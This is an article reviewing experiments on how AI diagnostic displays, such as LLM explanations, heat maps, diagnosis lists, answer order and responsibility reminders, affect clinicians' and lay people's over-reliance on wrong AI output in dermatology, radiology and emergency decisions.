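Xu and colleagues tested four displays on 623 people with no medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each participant judged 12 images, and the software was wrong about two of them. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the software's output.

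| Display | When the software was right | When the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's written explanations helped most when the software was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the software was usually right, they produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain prediction. If people always reacted as they did here, written explanations would keep this advantage until the software was wrong in about 42% of cases. A company that measured only average accuracy could therefore choose the display that causes the most over-reliance. The differences in average accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra harm from written explanations,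 compared with plain predictions, was statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the lead author's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

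The result is weaker evidence that physicians resist bad advice than it appears, because physicians who are right in about one case in nine have few correct diagnoses to abandon. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the software's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice, but her accuracy would stay the same. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need a task on which physicians usually do well without help.

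Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But a participant who ignored the AI could also fit this definition if they couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong. Medical training may well protect doctors to some extent, but this measure can't show whether the physicians relied less on the AI or knew more.

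In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the software and their confidence in their own diagnoses, compared with AI that gave no explanation. More trust is useful if it leads dermatologists to accept more of the software's correct answers, but it could also lead them to accept more of its wrong ones.

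### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The kind of explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

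Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their other results give little support for this conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis.

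Part of the advantage probably came from better output, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single answer. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for correctness, but it was not significant in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore help radiologists use good output without making them much better at rejecting bad output.

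Radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis suggested by the software more often when it topped a list of five than when it was the only answer. With the list, they gave the wrong diagnosis in 63.3% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if the explanation was wrong. With a single answer, the figures were 25.0% and 30.6%. The FDA's 2022 warning about single outputs would suggest the opposite result.

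The comparison does not settle the question, because the radiologists were responding to different sets of mistakes. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in five when it gave a single answer. Some radiologists would also have chosen the same wrong diagnosis without AI. Still, the experiment gives the FDA a reason not to assume that a list protects doctors from over-reliance.

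### Heat maps that halved the errors

The most encouraging results for explanations come from an experiment by Pesapane, which AuntMinnieEurope describes. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps, at least a month apart. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion categories by one step. When radiologists saw the AI's category before giving their own, they followed the wrong category in 36.1% of the altered cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

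On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heat maps. They therefore still benefited from correct AI output, but only a comparison with AI alone could show whether the heat maps reduced that benefit.

The heat maps always came last, so the radiologists had already seen the same wrong suggestions in the second phase. They may have become more suspicious or better at judging these mammograms. The researchers also altered the AI's categories, while the heat maps presumably still showed what had influenced its original output. A mismatch between the two could have exposed the planted errors, but a real AI error would not necessarily cause such a mismatch.

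In Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment, heat maps tended to make participants less sure of their diagnoses. Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the software found something but doesn't explain why it mattered, and that the map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends using it as a prompt to look again.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Many researchers recommend that clinicians reach their own diagnosis first, but the measured benefit is modest. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI changed to its wrong category in 33.9% of the altered cases, while those who saw the AI first chose that category in 36.1%. The two rates measure slightly different things, because radiologists who saw the AI first may have chosen the wrong category anyway, while those who answered first could be misled only if they had started with the right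 one.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before seeing the AI's output or to see the output first. Both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its output first, but final accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the two orders. This is perhaps because participants who saw the output first then had to reconsider each case with it hidden. A busy clinic would probably leave out that extra step.

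The order may matter more when the output includes a persuasive explanation. Xu and colleagues found that, with a language model's explanation, the share of physicians they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Zewe reports that the research team suggested doctors give a hypothesis first, and the software could then point out other conditions to consider.

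### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of the software's output can also influence decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only described the case with a flag, their decisions remained unbiased.

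This gives some support to replacing "Monitor" with the remaining chance of cancer. But the participants were already unbiased, so they could have kept their decisions unbiased simply by ignoring the flags. A family doctor who ignored a scanner's descriptive output would lose its help with melanomas she had missed.

### Making someone responsible

Some researchers propose making clinicians feel more accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of assigning responsibility in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, using four groups of 24 licensed physicians. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. They could revise their own diagnosis if GPT-5.2's was different.

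| What physicians read about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference, just as accountability had no significant effect on the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied. A label that tells doctors to use their own judgement may be equally ineffective if it only reminds them that the decision is theirs. The apparent loss with shared responsibility could be due to chance. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the 12.5-point gain when reminders appeared at disagreements.

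Liu and Wu did not report results separately for right and wrong advice. The physicians who received reminders changed more of their answers than the control group did, so the reminders do not seem to have reduced trust in general. These physicians may have corrected more of their own mistakes instead of rejecting more of the AI's mistakes. But physicians with shared responsibility also changed more answers, and their accuracy did not rise. If the difference in accuracy between these two groups is real, the reminders must have helped physicians choose when to switch.

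The reminders don't appear when a physician and the AI agree on the same wrong diagnosis, because disagreement triggers them. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might stop noticing the reminders after seeing them many times.

### Training and labels compared with design

The table compares the remedies by their effects on wrong and right output. None of the trials followed clinicians through months of routine use.

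| Remedy | Less harm from wrong output? | Did right output still help as much? | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Unknown; Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group | Unknown | 6 cases per trial |
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Not reported separately; overall score rose | Not reported separately | 6 cases |
| Language model's explanation (Xu and colleagues) | No, more harm to lay people; unclear for physicians | Lay people gained more; physicians may have gained less | 12 images |
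| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Little difference from a single answer | Probably | 20 cases |
| Heat maps on mammograms | Yes, but always tested last | Right output helped; no comparison with AI alone | One reading of 200 cases |
| Deciding first (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Final accuracy was similar | 12 images |
| Descriptive flags | Yes | Unknown | One web experiment |
| Reminders at disagreements (Liu and Wu) | Not reported separately; overall accuracy rose | Not reported separately | 10 cases |

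The evidence is stronger for design changes than for training or labels, mainly because researchers randomly assigned clinicians to different displays and compared their decisions. In Qazi and colleagues' trials, all participants had to be trained before entry, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The evidence on labels comes from people who knew how accurate a system was and still relied on it too much or too little. This suggests that information alone does little to correct the problem, but it does not show that a good course or a well-written label has no effect.

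None of these trials gave the same wrong advice to trained and untrained clinicians, or compared clinicians who had read a device's error rates with others who had not. None compared a course on a device's typical mistakes with a change to its display, or tested whether the two work better together. Those comparisons would need to include the software's real mistakes as well as planted ones, because a course or a warning light that helps clinicians catch errors invented by researchers may not help them catch real ones.
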